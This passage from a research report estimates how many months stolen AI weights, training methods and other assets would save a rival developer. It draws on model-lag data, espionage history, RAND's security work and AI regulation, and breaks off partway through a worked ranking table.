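|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 | 15 |
| 16× | 10 | 8 |
| 60× | 7 | 6 |

A tenfold gap is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and speculatively puts GPT-5 at $6.6 \times 10^{25}$. With a gap that large, a seven-month lag fits Scher's rates much better than the older threefold rate. This is only a rough check, because a developer can also invent better methods itself, and the compute figures for closed models are uncertain.

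Scher's rates include the effect of distillation, which he regards as a normal way to catch up. They therefore describe how quickly followers catch up in practice, and would probably be lower if every company could stop others from training on its outputs.

### Reasoning models, from release to replication

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Reasoning models were a large advance. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* identifies them as the first clear break in the trend of AI capabilities in about five years. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from customers and didn't publish the training recipe, but competitors could see that the approach worked.

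| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3, a better reasoning model |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its own reasoning model |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 |
| 13 June 2025 | MiniMax releases a reasoning model, M1 |
| 27 January 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher than o3 |

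DeepSeek needed about four months to release R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. It apparently needed less compute too. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek also published its method in January 2025, so any competent developer could then learn it by reading the paper.

It isn't clear how much of DeepSeek's speed came from its own research. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking o1's hidden reasoning, and the September advisory alleges that DeepSeek used American models to create training data for R1. The version of R1 trained without worked examples shows that DeepSeek could train a reasoning model without such data, but the data could still have made R1 better or quicker to develop.

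A theft before o1's release could have saved DeepSeek more than those four months. If a company keeps a method secret for $h$ months before releasing a product that reveals it, and a rival then needs $m$ months to copy it, a theft $t$ months after the discovery can save at most

$$h + m - t$$

months. Suppose OpenAI had known how to train reasoning models eight months before it released one. A theft on the first day could have saved DeepSeek up to a year. The saving would have shrunk by a month for each month that passed, and would have been smaller still if DeepSeek had been about to discover the method independently.

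OpenAI also kept its lead in applying the basic idea for longer than it kept the idea secret. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139 and o3 scored 147, a gap about as wide as the one between the best open and closed models in early 2026. The first Chinese model to overtake o3 was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement, and its margin was too small to be statistically meaningful. OpenAI's rivals had known the general method for almost all of that time. They may have lacked the better exercises, data and training settings behind o3, or just the compute, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

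### Why secrets can be valuable even when lags are short

If Chinese companies are only seven months behind, that lag already includes the effects of every leak, every hire and every distilled answer. If those had together saved them five months, the lag with only public knowledge would be 12 months. The seven-month figure is therefore not an upper limit on the time that secrets could save them. A company that stopped protecting its secrets because of that figure could see the lag shrink.

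Measuring the lag between public models also leaves out unreleased work. OpenAI had results from o3 a month before R1 came out, so DeepSeek was further behind than a comparison of released models would show. Epoch AI warns that its four-month figure may be too low, both for this reason and because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. A thief who took a method from a model still in training would gain both the public lag and the time left before release.

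A rival can be only slightly behind overall but far behind on a particular secret. It might lack a competitor's best data filter, for example, and make up for it with a better architecture. If it stole the filter, it could have both, and might even take the lead. But a lag can also come from having less compute rather than from missing secrets. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities has stayed fairly steady mainly because the gap in compute has. If so, a rival that learned every secret might still be some months behind.

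The time competitors take to match a product is most informative about methods that the product reveals, such as reasoning before answering. Competitors have to discover hidden methods, such as data filters and reward designs, themselves or learn them from someone who knows, which could take far longer than matching the product.

A company could use its own history to estimate how long its methods stay secret. For each important method from the past few years, it could record when its staff first showed that the method worked and when someone outside first published or released an equivalent. It should include methods that nobody else has found yet, counting their age so far as a minimum, because leaving them out would make the estimate too short.

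## What the thief must already have

A stolen training recipe can help a developer that has idle chips and can start a run at once much more than one that has to wait a year for chips. By the time the chips arrive, the waiting developer might have worked out an equally good recipe itself.

Let $r$ be the time the recipient would need to develop the method on its own, $r'$ the time it needs to get the stolen version working, and $c$ the time it needs to get everything else in place. If the two kinds of work can go on side by side, the theft saves

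$$\Delta = \max(r, c) - \max(r', c)$$

Suppose $r$ is nine months and $r'$ is two. The theft saves seven months if everything else is ready within two months, five months if it takes four, and nothing if it takes nine or more. This example simplifies real projects, where developing a recipe also takes chips.

### Chips

The table shows how long a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take on chips that each do $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training.

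| Chips | Current recipe | Stolen recipe that needs a third of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 3.2 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days |

The developer with 10,000 chips gains the most, because a run that was barely practical becomes routine. The developer with 1,000 chips still can't train the model in a reasonable time. It could use the recipe on a smaller model, but a method that works better at larger scale would help it less.

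Stealing a method also doesn't reduce any gap in compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations can make up for a tenfold gap, partly because large companies copy from small ones too. Small companies can more easily risk trying unusual methods, though, because a failed run costs them less.

### Compute or "secret sauce"?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from methods that only its developer has. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

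$$\ln\left(\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is model $i$'s score, corrected for guessing, and $c_i$ is its training compute. $\delta_t$ measures progress shared by all developers, using three release periods of roughly equal length. The "secret sauce" term, $\nu_j$, measures how much better or worse developer $j$'s models do than their compute and release date would predict. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the individual model.

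Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the left side of the equation, so any other effect of size $e$ is equivalent to multiplying compute by $10^{e/0.79}$. Models from the last period score 0.69 higher than models of the same size from the first, so shared progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 7.5.

| Source of difference | Equivalent factor in compute |
|---|---|
| Shared progress between the first and last periods | 7.5 |
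| Most efficient developers compared with small developers | About 61 |
| Models from the same developer, 90th percentile compared with 10th | 41 |
| Actual growth in compute between the best early model and the best late one | About 5,000 |

The last row explains the main result, that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the corrected score rose from 30% to 85%, an increase of 2.5 on the equation's scale. Growth in compute alone would have added 2.9. Methods matter more below the frontier. Among ten major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and company methods contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did.

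The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, is an outsider's estimate and looks too high. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the same model assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, which would give roughly $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ to $5.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Compute would then account for 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5 points, so it would still be the main cause, but other factors would explain more of the total. When Mertens and colleagues dropped the models with guessed compute, the best remaining one was DeepSeek-V3, and compute had contributed about twice as much as shared progress.

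The 61-fold figure probably exaggerates what a company knows. The study counts compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, which leaves out the compute behind any teacher model. The smallest model to reach 15% was Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Its listed compute covers training on only about 100 billion tokens, because Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model it had already trained. Microsoft's 60-fold advantage may have a similar cause, since its Phi models learned largely from synthetic text. The sample is also less varied than it seems, because 770 of the models are versions of 211 base models.

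The study relies mainly on one test, though a repeat with hard mathematics problems gave similar results. It excludes ten reasoning models, and adding them made frontier progress look less dependent on scale. The data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning.

### What stealing the sauce would be worth

Stolen methods could add more than 10 or 20%. The frontier result compares models whose compute differed several-thousandfold, but two companies that train with similar compute in the same month can differ only in methods, data and luck, so a theft could decide which is ahead.

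The regression gives a rough value for one such theft. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold and DeepSeek's is 2.3-fold, so OpenAI got about 4.6 times as much from each unit of compute as DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had closed that whole gap through theft, it would have saved about seven months at 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, or ten months at sixfold. If it had a tenth of OpenAI's chips, the theft would have raised its effective compute from about 2% of OpenAI's to 10%.

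But OpenAI's figure is extremely uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.2 to more than 500 times small developers' efficiency. The data can't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI had any secret sauce in this sense, although they do show it for Microsoft, Nvidia and several others.

A developer's secret sauce includes everything it does consistently well, such as choosing data, fine-tuning and fixing faults in its systems, so a thief couldn't copy it as a single thing. The 41-fold spread within companies suggests that even the owners can't get their best results every time, so a thief who took the recipe for one model might get a poor recipe. Some of that spread, though, comes from models built for different purposes.

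### Data and engineers

For pretraining, data is the easiest of these complements to find, because anyone can download trillions of tokens of web text. A stolen filter would work on that text immediately. Data for reinforcement learning is harder to find, because a recipe for it requires well-tested exercises that suit the model. Some data, like the coding sessions behind Cursor's benchmark, comes only from having a product in use, so a rival without a similar product would have nothing comparable.

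To turn a recipe into a working run, engineers need to understand unfamiliar code, find settings that suit their own chips and data, and tell whether a bad result comes from a poor method or their own mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a recipient without the full set of resources might use a stolen insight to close one gap instead of trying to reproduce a whole system.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

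Some of what engineers know isn't in any document. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes definitions by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie that distinguish it from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so copy in a file. Tacit knowledge usually passes from person to person as they work together.

Their main example is nuclear weapons. Manhattan Project physicists expected the hard part to be making plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

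MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, because anyone starting again from the documents would have to rediscover much of the skill. Their evidence, drawn from historical records and designers' recollections, supports the claim that documents aren't enough, but it doesn't show how many months of delay the missing skill would cause.

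Training a large model involves similar skill. A document may include an instruction to lower the learning rate if a run becomes unstable. Someone who has watched twenty large runs may know which instabilities will pass and which will ruin a month's work, but might struggle to write down how to tell them apart. A rival that hires that person gains judgment that the stolen document doesn't provide.

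### The Soviet bomb

In October 1941, Soviet intelligence obtained a British report which concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, but nobody used it for about a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

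Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. He also told them about a property of plutonium that they couldn't have measured, because they had none. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, decided to copy the American design because that was the quickest route. The physicist Rudolf Peierls explained in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that Kurchatov's colleagues still had to check everything themselves, because they couldn't be sure Fuchs's description was reliable.

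A lack of materials then delayed the bomb. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for ore. The reactor that made the plutonium started up in June 1948, three years after Fuchs had described the bomb, and the first test followed in August 1949. Kurchatov had originally aimed for 1947. The crash programme took four years, about as long as the Manhattan Project, though in a country devastated by the war.

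Holloway believes that the stolen secrets cut months or even years off the Soviet programme, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). He also reports that Soviet scientists found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The raw material may therefore have saved as much time as some of the secrets did.

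The scientists mattered too. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists were good enough to have built a bomb without the intelligence, only more slowly. They also coped with bad intelligence. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that turned out to be misleading. One group of theorists received them, but the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953 came from Andrei Sakharov, who was in a second group that had not. A thief who takes unfinished AI research could likewise spend months on an idea that its owner is about to abandon.

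### Decades of industrial espionage

The bomb is a single case, but East Germany provides something closer to a statistical test because records of its foreign intelligence service survived. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records to compare total factor productivity in industries that received a lot of stolen information with that in industries that received little. Total factor productivity is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

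East German industries that received more stolen information closed more of their productivity gap with West Germany. Without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. That is around 0.7% a year over about two decades. A small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and industries closer to the West German frontier gained more.

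The working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes a database of 189,725 pieces of information, more than half of which concerned computers and electronics. The main threat to the comparison is that spies may have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson separately examined information from informants who were already in place at the start, and what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects.

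The working paper estimates that West German productivity in electronics was 416% higher than East German in 1989, and would have been 562% higher without espionage. The authors later revised their overall estimate, so these figures are approximate. Even a huge volume of stolen information seems to have slowed East Germany's decline in electronics without letting it catch up. Espionage also tended to displace the country's own research, which the study measures by patent applications. An AI developer that relied on stolen recipes might likewise let its own research weaken.

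More recent evidence suggests that a victim's losses can be much larger than the thief's gains. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) studied 164 publicly disclosed cases involving American companies, with China as the beneficiary in 80% of them. Revenue and research spending at the targeted companies fell by about 40% within five years, while unsuccessful attempts had no such effect. American exports in the targeted industries fell by 60% over a decade, but Chinese exports showed no net gain.

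Kao and Tadepalli infer that Chinese firms couldn't capture the full advantage. That fits the idea of missing complements. But exports are an indirect measure, because a company could use stolen technology to sell more at home or to improve a product it doesn't export.

### How AI differs

A copied weights file works exactly like the original, so a rival with suitable chips and serving software can run a stolen model within days. The rival needs none of the skill that went into training the model, though it would need that skill to train a successor. By contrast, Fuchs could send the Soviet Union only a description of a bomb, and the country had to build an industry before it could use what he sent.

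AI developers can also test ideas more cheaply than weapons designers could. An engineer who doubts a stolen method can try it on a small model within a week. The historical cases may therefore overstate how long it takes to learn to use a stolen method, except for methods that work only in large runs, where each test is slow and expensive.

AI systems can now also supply some of the skill a thief lacks. An agent can read half a million lines of undocumented code, explain what a setting does and try hundreds of alternatives overnight. OpenAI's agents can do most run monitoring, which used to depend heavily on experience. But a rival with different chips would still need specialists to write serving code.

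It's unclear whether this favours thieves. Their victims have the same agents, often better ones, and more chips to run them on. In April 2026 Epoch AI called the resulting speed-up of companies' own research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected it to grow. METR's October estimate for Anthropic suggests it has grown. Agents may help a weak developer use a stolen recipe, but they may also make it outdated sooner.

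AI agents could increase the amount of know-how a thief can steal. The system usually keeps a transcript of each step an agent takes, whereas an engineer who abandons an idea after a bad result may never record the reasons. As agents do more of the research, a company's logs could come to contain much of the practical knowledge that used to be safe because nobody had written it down.

### Which recipient could use what

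The four recipients from the start of the report lack different things, so different assets would help them.

| Recipient | What it has | Assets it could use soon | Assets it would struggle to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-rich competitor | Chips, data and engineers | Results of large experiments, including failures; new pretraining methods; weights of an unreleased model | Serving code for chips it doesn't own |
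| Skilled developer short of chips | Engineers, data, some chips | Methods that save compute; tested exercises and reward designs; kernels for its own chips; weights, as a teacher or starting point | Methods that pay off only in the largest runs; weights, as a large research workforce |
| Small developer | Some engineers, few chips | Post-training recipes, data filters and agent scaffolds, applied to open models | Recipes for pretraining models with trillions of weights; software for very large clusters |
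| Criminal group that doesn't train models | None of the complements | None, for development | All of them, unless it finds a buyer |

The compute-rich competitor would gain mainly from lessons that take a large training run to learn, since it already has its own version of most other methods. It is also the recipient best able to run thousands of copies of a stolen model as researchers, which would help if that model is clearly better than its own.

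A given gain in efficiency may save the most months for a skilled developer that is short of chips, because its compute grows slowly and its staff can adopt a new method quickly. The East German results are consistent with this, since industries closer to the frontier gained more from what they received. But the developer's chip supply still limits what it can run. A method that takes a month on 100,000 chips would take most of a year on 10,000.

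For a small developer, the best openly released model is usually a better starting point than a stolen one. A leading closed model probably fills several terabytes, so holding one copy in memory would take dozens of chips that the developer could otherwise use for training. The developer could try a stolen post-training recipe with far fewer resources, although it might have to adapt the recipe's exercises to a weaker model.

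The criminal group's own abilities hardly matter because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a thief who can't use an insight may sell it to someone who can. A sale takes time, and the buyer has to check the material, as Kurchatov's colleagues did. Weights are easy to check because the buyer can run them, but a recipe may take weeks of experiments to test. A company that loses a file to criminals should base its damage estimate on the best-equipped developer likely to buy it.

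## Ranking the assets

A company deciding what to protect has to compare things as different as a weights file, a training trick and a list of failed experiments. Several published methods help with part of this comparison, but none ranks a developer's assets by how much each would speed up a rival.

### RAND's six characteristics

For know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer six characteristics that a company can use when it decides which insights to classify and protect.

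| Characteristic | What the company would ask |
|---|---|
| Size and complexity | Could someone explain it in a few sentences, or does it take tens of thousands of lines of code? |
| Access | How many employees need it for their work? |
| Medium and location | Is it in code, documents, weights or only people's memories? |
| Observability | Could an outsider work it out from the product? |
| Transferability | Does it work with other models, chips and tasks? |
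| Shelf life | How long before something better replaces it or someone else finds it? |

The first four describe how hard an insight is to protect, and the last two affect how much it is worth to a thief. Observability arguably affects both, because if a rival can work out a method from the finished product, stealing it saves them only the time before release.

An insight such as a training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. Each form needs different protection, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't prescribe a set of controls for each type of insight.

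Their evidence comes mainly from 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part remotely. The experts rated which attacks were feasible for adversaries of different strengths and how well various protections would work. The researchers also interviewed eight of them at more length. Where the two sets of ratings didn't match, the researchers adjusted their five proposed security levels.

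That is a reasonable way to calibrate defences, but it reveals little about which insights matter most. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, and only one in AI safety. The others worked in fields such as security engineering, hardware security and human intelligence.

The study also reports no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. This is a judgement, since nobody assigned values to a set of insights and calculated the correlation. If it is right, a company can't assume that guarding a few large, obvious assets will protect most of what matters.

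Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly leave it to the companies to rank insights and quantify the harm from losing one. But some of the disagreements they report are hard to settle without such an estimate. Their experts mostly agreed that the strictest protections were effective and costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs. They also warn in the study's summary that theft could "compress years of AI progress". If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a theft would have to provide a 225-fold gain to save a rival two years, and the rival would have to be at least two years from matching that gain by other means.

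### The best ten kilobytes of the month

In his security forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean imagines ranking everything a company learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes of plain text or code, roughly 1,700 words. He counts a company as secure against a given class of attacker if there is a 95% chance that the attacker gets no more than one kilobyte of that material.

Dean uses this definition to argue that secrets are harder to protect than weights. He calls the difference between 1 KB of secrets and 2 TB of weights "around a million times", but his figures give a ratio of two billion. The larger ratio strengthens his argument, because limiting how much data can leave a data centre helps protect terabytes of weights but does almost nothing to protect a secret that fits in a paragraph.

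The fixed limit is useful because it forces a company to choose. However, Dean doesn't explain how to judge usefulness, and counting kilobytes can hide large differences in value. If each kilobyte on the list is half as useful as the one above it, the top kilobyte holds half the total value and the bottom one about 0.1%, but a leak of either counts the same.

The one-month window also excludes a method that the company discovered ten weeks ago, even if no rival has it. A company could instead keep a running list and remove an item only when it becomes public or obsolete. It would also need a separate list for large assets such as cluster software, which cannot fit into 10 KB.

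Dean expected about 2,000 employees to have access to more than a tenth of the top 10 KB through 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* estimates that only dozens of people at a company need the main implementation details of any one breakthrough. If both are roughly right, a company could greatly restrict access without stopping anyone's work. However, Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that progress on a research problem may slow when fewer people can see it.

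### Critical assets in other fields

Organisations outside AI have been ranking their assets for decades. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, developed a method called crown jewels analysis. Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, apply it to places such as power plants:

1. List the organisation's objectives, such as supplying uninterrupted power.
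2. Identify the tasks that each objective depends on.
3. Identify the system functions that those tasks need.
4. Identify the equipment and software that provide each function.

Staff then score every link by what would happen if the lower item failed, from no loss to total failure of the objective. Analysts can simulate the failure of one or more assets and trace the effects upwards. The exercise combines knowledge that no single employee has. According to MITRE (2021), organisations already know many of their crown jewels, but the analysis confirms these and also finds unexpected ones.

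This method measures what the owner would lose if an asset stopped working, but an owner whose asset is copied still has the original. A data centre's power supply would score very high, but a rival gains nothing by learning how it works. A list of failed experiments would score close to zero, because the owner could train its next model without it, yet the list could save a rival months.

An AI company could adapt the method by choosing a capability the rival wants, listing the tasks and functions needed to reach it, and marking the ones the rival can't yet perform. The assets to protect are those that would fill these gaps. If the rival has two gaps and a stolen asset fills only one, the theft may not help until the rival closes the other.

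The American military's approach comes closer to measuring a lead. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines critical program information as elements of a capability, which can include software algorithms, that give American forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine that advantage. The consequence of a compromise depends partly on the time and resources the United States would need to regain its advantage.

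The military definition measures the owner's recovery time, which can differ from the time the thief saves. The owner might need a year to develop another advantage of the same size, even if the rival would have found the stolen method on its own in four months. An AI company using this definition would have to subtract the part of its lead that was about to disappear anyway.

DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a training guide, combines the consequence with exposure (how likely an adversary is to obtain the item) and threat (the adversary's interest and skill in obtaining it). The department's assessments of individual countries also cover their "ability to assimilate" a technology. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a rival has the chips, data and engineers to use what it steals.

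### How well do experts agree?

A company could follow such a procedure and still get an unreliable list. *Critical Program Information (CPI) Test Vector* (Donatelli, 2013) describes the nearest thing to a test. Donatelli, an engineer at the defence company Raytheon, asked 26 government and industry experts which of 29 items were critical. They answered by gut feeling and judged 16 critical, with government votes counting for 80% of the result. Donatelli then checked which items would have counted as critical under three written definitions.

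| Definition | Critical items found, out of 16 | Other items wrongly included, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Official definition at the time | 8 | 3 |
| Official definition plus the department's guidebook | 10 | 6 |
| Definition proposed by an industry association | 14 | 3 |

Adding the guidebook found two more critical items but doubled the false alarms. These figures measure agreement with a panel, not actual harm, and the panel was almost evenly split on some items, such as the keys for military GPS. The department has since replaced its definition, but slides from NDIA (2023), the industry association, suggest that the open-ended examples in the newer definition still contribute to confusion.

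The panel's votes also show why an AI company shouldn't use military lists unchanged. Only 24% of the weighted vote was for counting a technology as critical if it greatly reduced cost without improving performance. In AI, a cheaper training method lets a developer build a better model on the same budget, so leaving out technologies that only reduce cost would exclude some of the most valuable secrets.

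How long an asset stays valuable matters in both fields. An NDIA presentation argues that protecting old technology takes money away from new capability. An AI company that never removed anything from its list of protected assets would have the same problem much sooner, because its methods become outdated in months.

### Weights or insights?

RAND's 2024 study concentrated on weights because they encode a model's core capabilities. Sella Nevo, who worked on that study and on the 2026 one about insights, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the other things a thief needs are "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights (*Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*).

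Situational Awareness, by contrast, argues that algorithmic secrets matter more than model weights in the near term. Aschenbrenner thinks that stealing GPT-4's weights without the training recipe would have done little for China, but that the secrets American companies would discover over the following years could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. He compares this with export controls on chips, which he thinks raise Chinese developers' compute costs by perhaps a factor of three.

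The two arguments rest on different premises.

| | Weights | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | The thief can run the model almost immediately | The thief can get the method working |
| Benefit | Running the model speeds up the thief's research | The method improves every later model the thief trains |
| Counterfactual | The thief has no other model as good | The thief wouldn't soon learn the method another way |

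**Readiness** favours weights, because a stolen model can run within days but an unfamiliar method may need weeks of tests.

**Benefit** is the main point of disagreement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the advantage from an early theft of reinforcement learning from human feedback would have "compounded" across model generations. But a method that triples effective compute does so only once. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, it brings every later model forward by the same 4.9 months. The lead grows only if the method also helps the thief find new methods faster.

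The benefit of stolen weights can last too, because a rival that uses the model as a researcher keeps the resulting discoveries after the model is obsolete. Stolen weights and training gains should therefore be compared by how many months each saves the rival. If the rival would have built an equally good model six months later, the stolen one would have to make its research 5.3 times as fast to save as much time as a threefold training gain. If the rival is 18 months behind, making research 1.4 times as fast is enough.

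Aschenbrenner's estimate looks weakest on how soon a rival could make the same gains without theft. Stealing a 10- to 100-fold gain would save 10 to 20 months only if the rival couldn't have got it sooner another way. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and the next breakthroughs to come from areas such as reinforcement learning. Reasoning models did come from reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek released one comparable to OpenAI's first within about four months. Leaks or distillation may have helped, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that a secret worth ten times the compute may not stay secret for long once a product reveals it.

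Aschenbrenner also argues that methods need strong protection before weights do, because companies develop the methods for a future system years before they have its weights. He thinks weights become decisive once a model can automate AI research, because a thief could then use the stolen model to invent its own methods. Models already do a substantial part of that research, so protecting methods and protecting weights are becoming urgent at the same time.

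The choice between weights and methods may be less sharp in practice. Banerjee notes that an attacker able to steal a company's weights has probably stolen many of its methods as well, though someone can learn a method in conversation without having access to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend securing the weights first, then adding protection for insights. They also allow for different priorities, so a company might use the second-highest of their five security levels for its weights and the second-lowest for its insights.

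Protecting insights is the less mature of the two tasks. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls the field of securing algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped". Aschenbrenner is more hopeful because quantitative trading firms manage to keep their secrets, even though, according to people he spoke to, an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out such a firm's advantage.

### What laws and company policies protect

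Most AI-specific rules deal with weights. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. It has no similar requirement for training methods, although it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models from unauthorised access, release and theft. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the accompanying code of practice expects measures such as encryption, access controls, protection against insiders and independent testing. These apply until the developer publicly releases the model or securely deletes it. Some of them would also make methods harder to steal, but the duty is to protect the model.

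In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights (numerical parameters) of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. In May the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The rule would have controlled deliberate transfers, not theft, and its new control on AI models covered their weights but not the methods used to train them.

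A 2024 US national security memorandum told the committee that reviews foreign investment to look closely at deals involving "critical technical artifacts". Lawfare explains that these are items that could significantly reduce the cost of obtaining, recreating or using AI capabilities. The definition depends on what a recipient could do with an item, whatever its form, so it can cover a short training recipe as well as a weights file.

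American trade secret law also covers methods. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the default protection for algorithms and source code, and lists three conditions. The information must not be generally known, its secrecy must give it economic value, and the owner must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Information that others could readily work out doesn't qualify, so the law applies a crude version of the counterfactual test. But companies often call something a trade secret without showing that it meets these conditions, so the label alone is poor evidence of value.

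| Rule or standard | Weights | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights | No matching requirement |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers must protect the model from theft | Protected only incidentally |
| US export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn | Exporters would have needed a licence | Outside the control on AI models |
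| US memorandum of 2024 | Included if they significantly cut a recipient's costs | Included on the same basis |
| US trade secret law | Protected if they meet the three conditions | Protected on the same basis |
| Draft standard for security level 5 | Included | Included |

The last row refers to a proposed standard for protection against the most capable states. Its *Threat Model* lists the assets to protect as the models themselves, research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities, and models' inputs and outputs. It includes outputs because a rival could use them for distillation. The standard is meant for a company close to automating AI research, which may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it to customers.

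Companies' published safety policies have also tended to concentrate on weights. Anthropic said it adopted stricter security in May 2025 to make weights harder to steal. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had five levels of security for weights, and the company put itself at the lowest. These policies don't show everything a company protects. For example, Anthropic's redactions to METR's report protected facts about its research.

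The emphasis on weights isn't strong evidence that stealing them would speed up a rival most. SB 53, the EU's rules and the companies' safety policies aim mainly to prevent catastrophic misuse, and a finished model matters more for misuse than a training recipe does. A weights file is also much easier to define in a law than a recipe, and an inspector can check who has access to it.

### A worked ranking

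Scoring each asset from 1 to 5 for gain, usability, counterfactual delay and shelf life, then averaging the scores, can give a high rank to an asset the rival can't use. Serving software that won't run on the rival's chips might get 5 for gain, delay and shelf life and 1 for usability. Its average would be 4, although it would save the rival nothing.

Estimating everything in months avoids this problem. Let $G$ be the time that the asset's efficiency gain would save at the recipient's scale, $a$ the time the recipient needs to get it working, $D$ the time it would take to develop an equivalent itself, and $L$ the shelf life, counted here as the time before something at least as good becomes public. The recipient benefits only from having the asset earlier than it otherwise would, so the saving is roughly

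$$\Delta = \min\big(G,\ \min(D, L) - a\big)$$

or zero if the result is negative. For weights that make research $r$ times as fast, the earlier formula becomes

$$\Delta = \big(\min(D, L) - a\big)\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

The tables apply these formulas to five generic assets. All the inputs are made up for the example. The first recipient is a compute-rich competitor whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

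| Asset | Assumed gain | $a$ | $D$ | $L$ | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining method | 3× compute | 1 | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Records of failed large experiments | 1.5× compute | 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Tested exercises and reward designs | 1.3× compute | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Serving software | 1.2× compute | 6 | 12 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Weights of an unreleased model | 1.3× research speed | 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.6 |

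The second recipient is a skilled developer short of chips, whose effective compute grows sixfold a year. The assets' shelf lives stay the same because they depend on what becomes public, but most of the other inputs change.

| Asset | Assumed gain | $a$ | $D$ | $L$ | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
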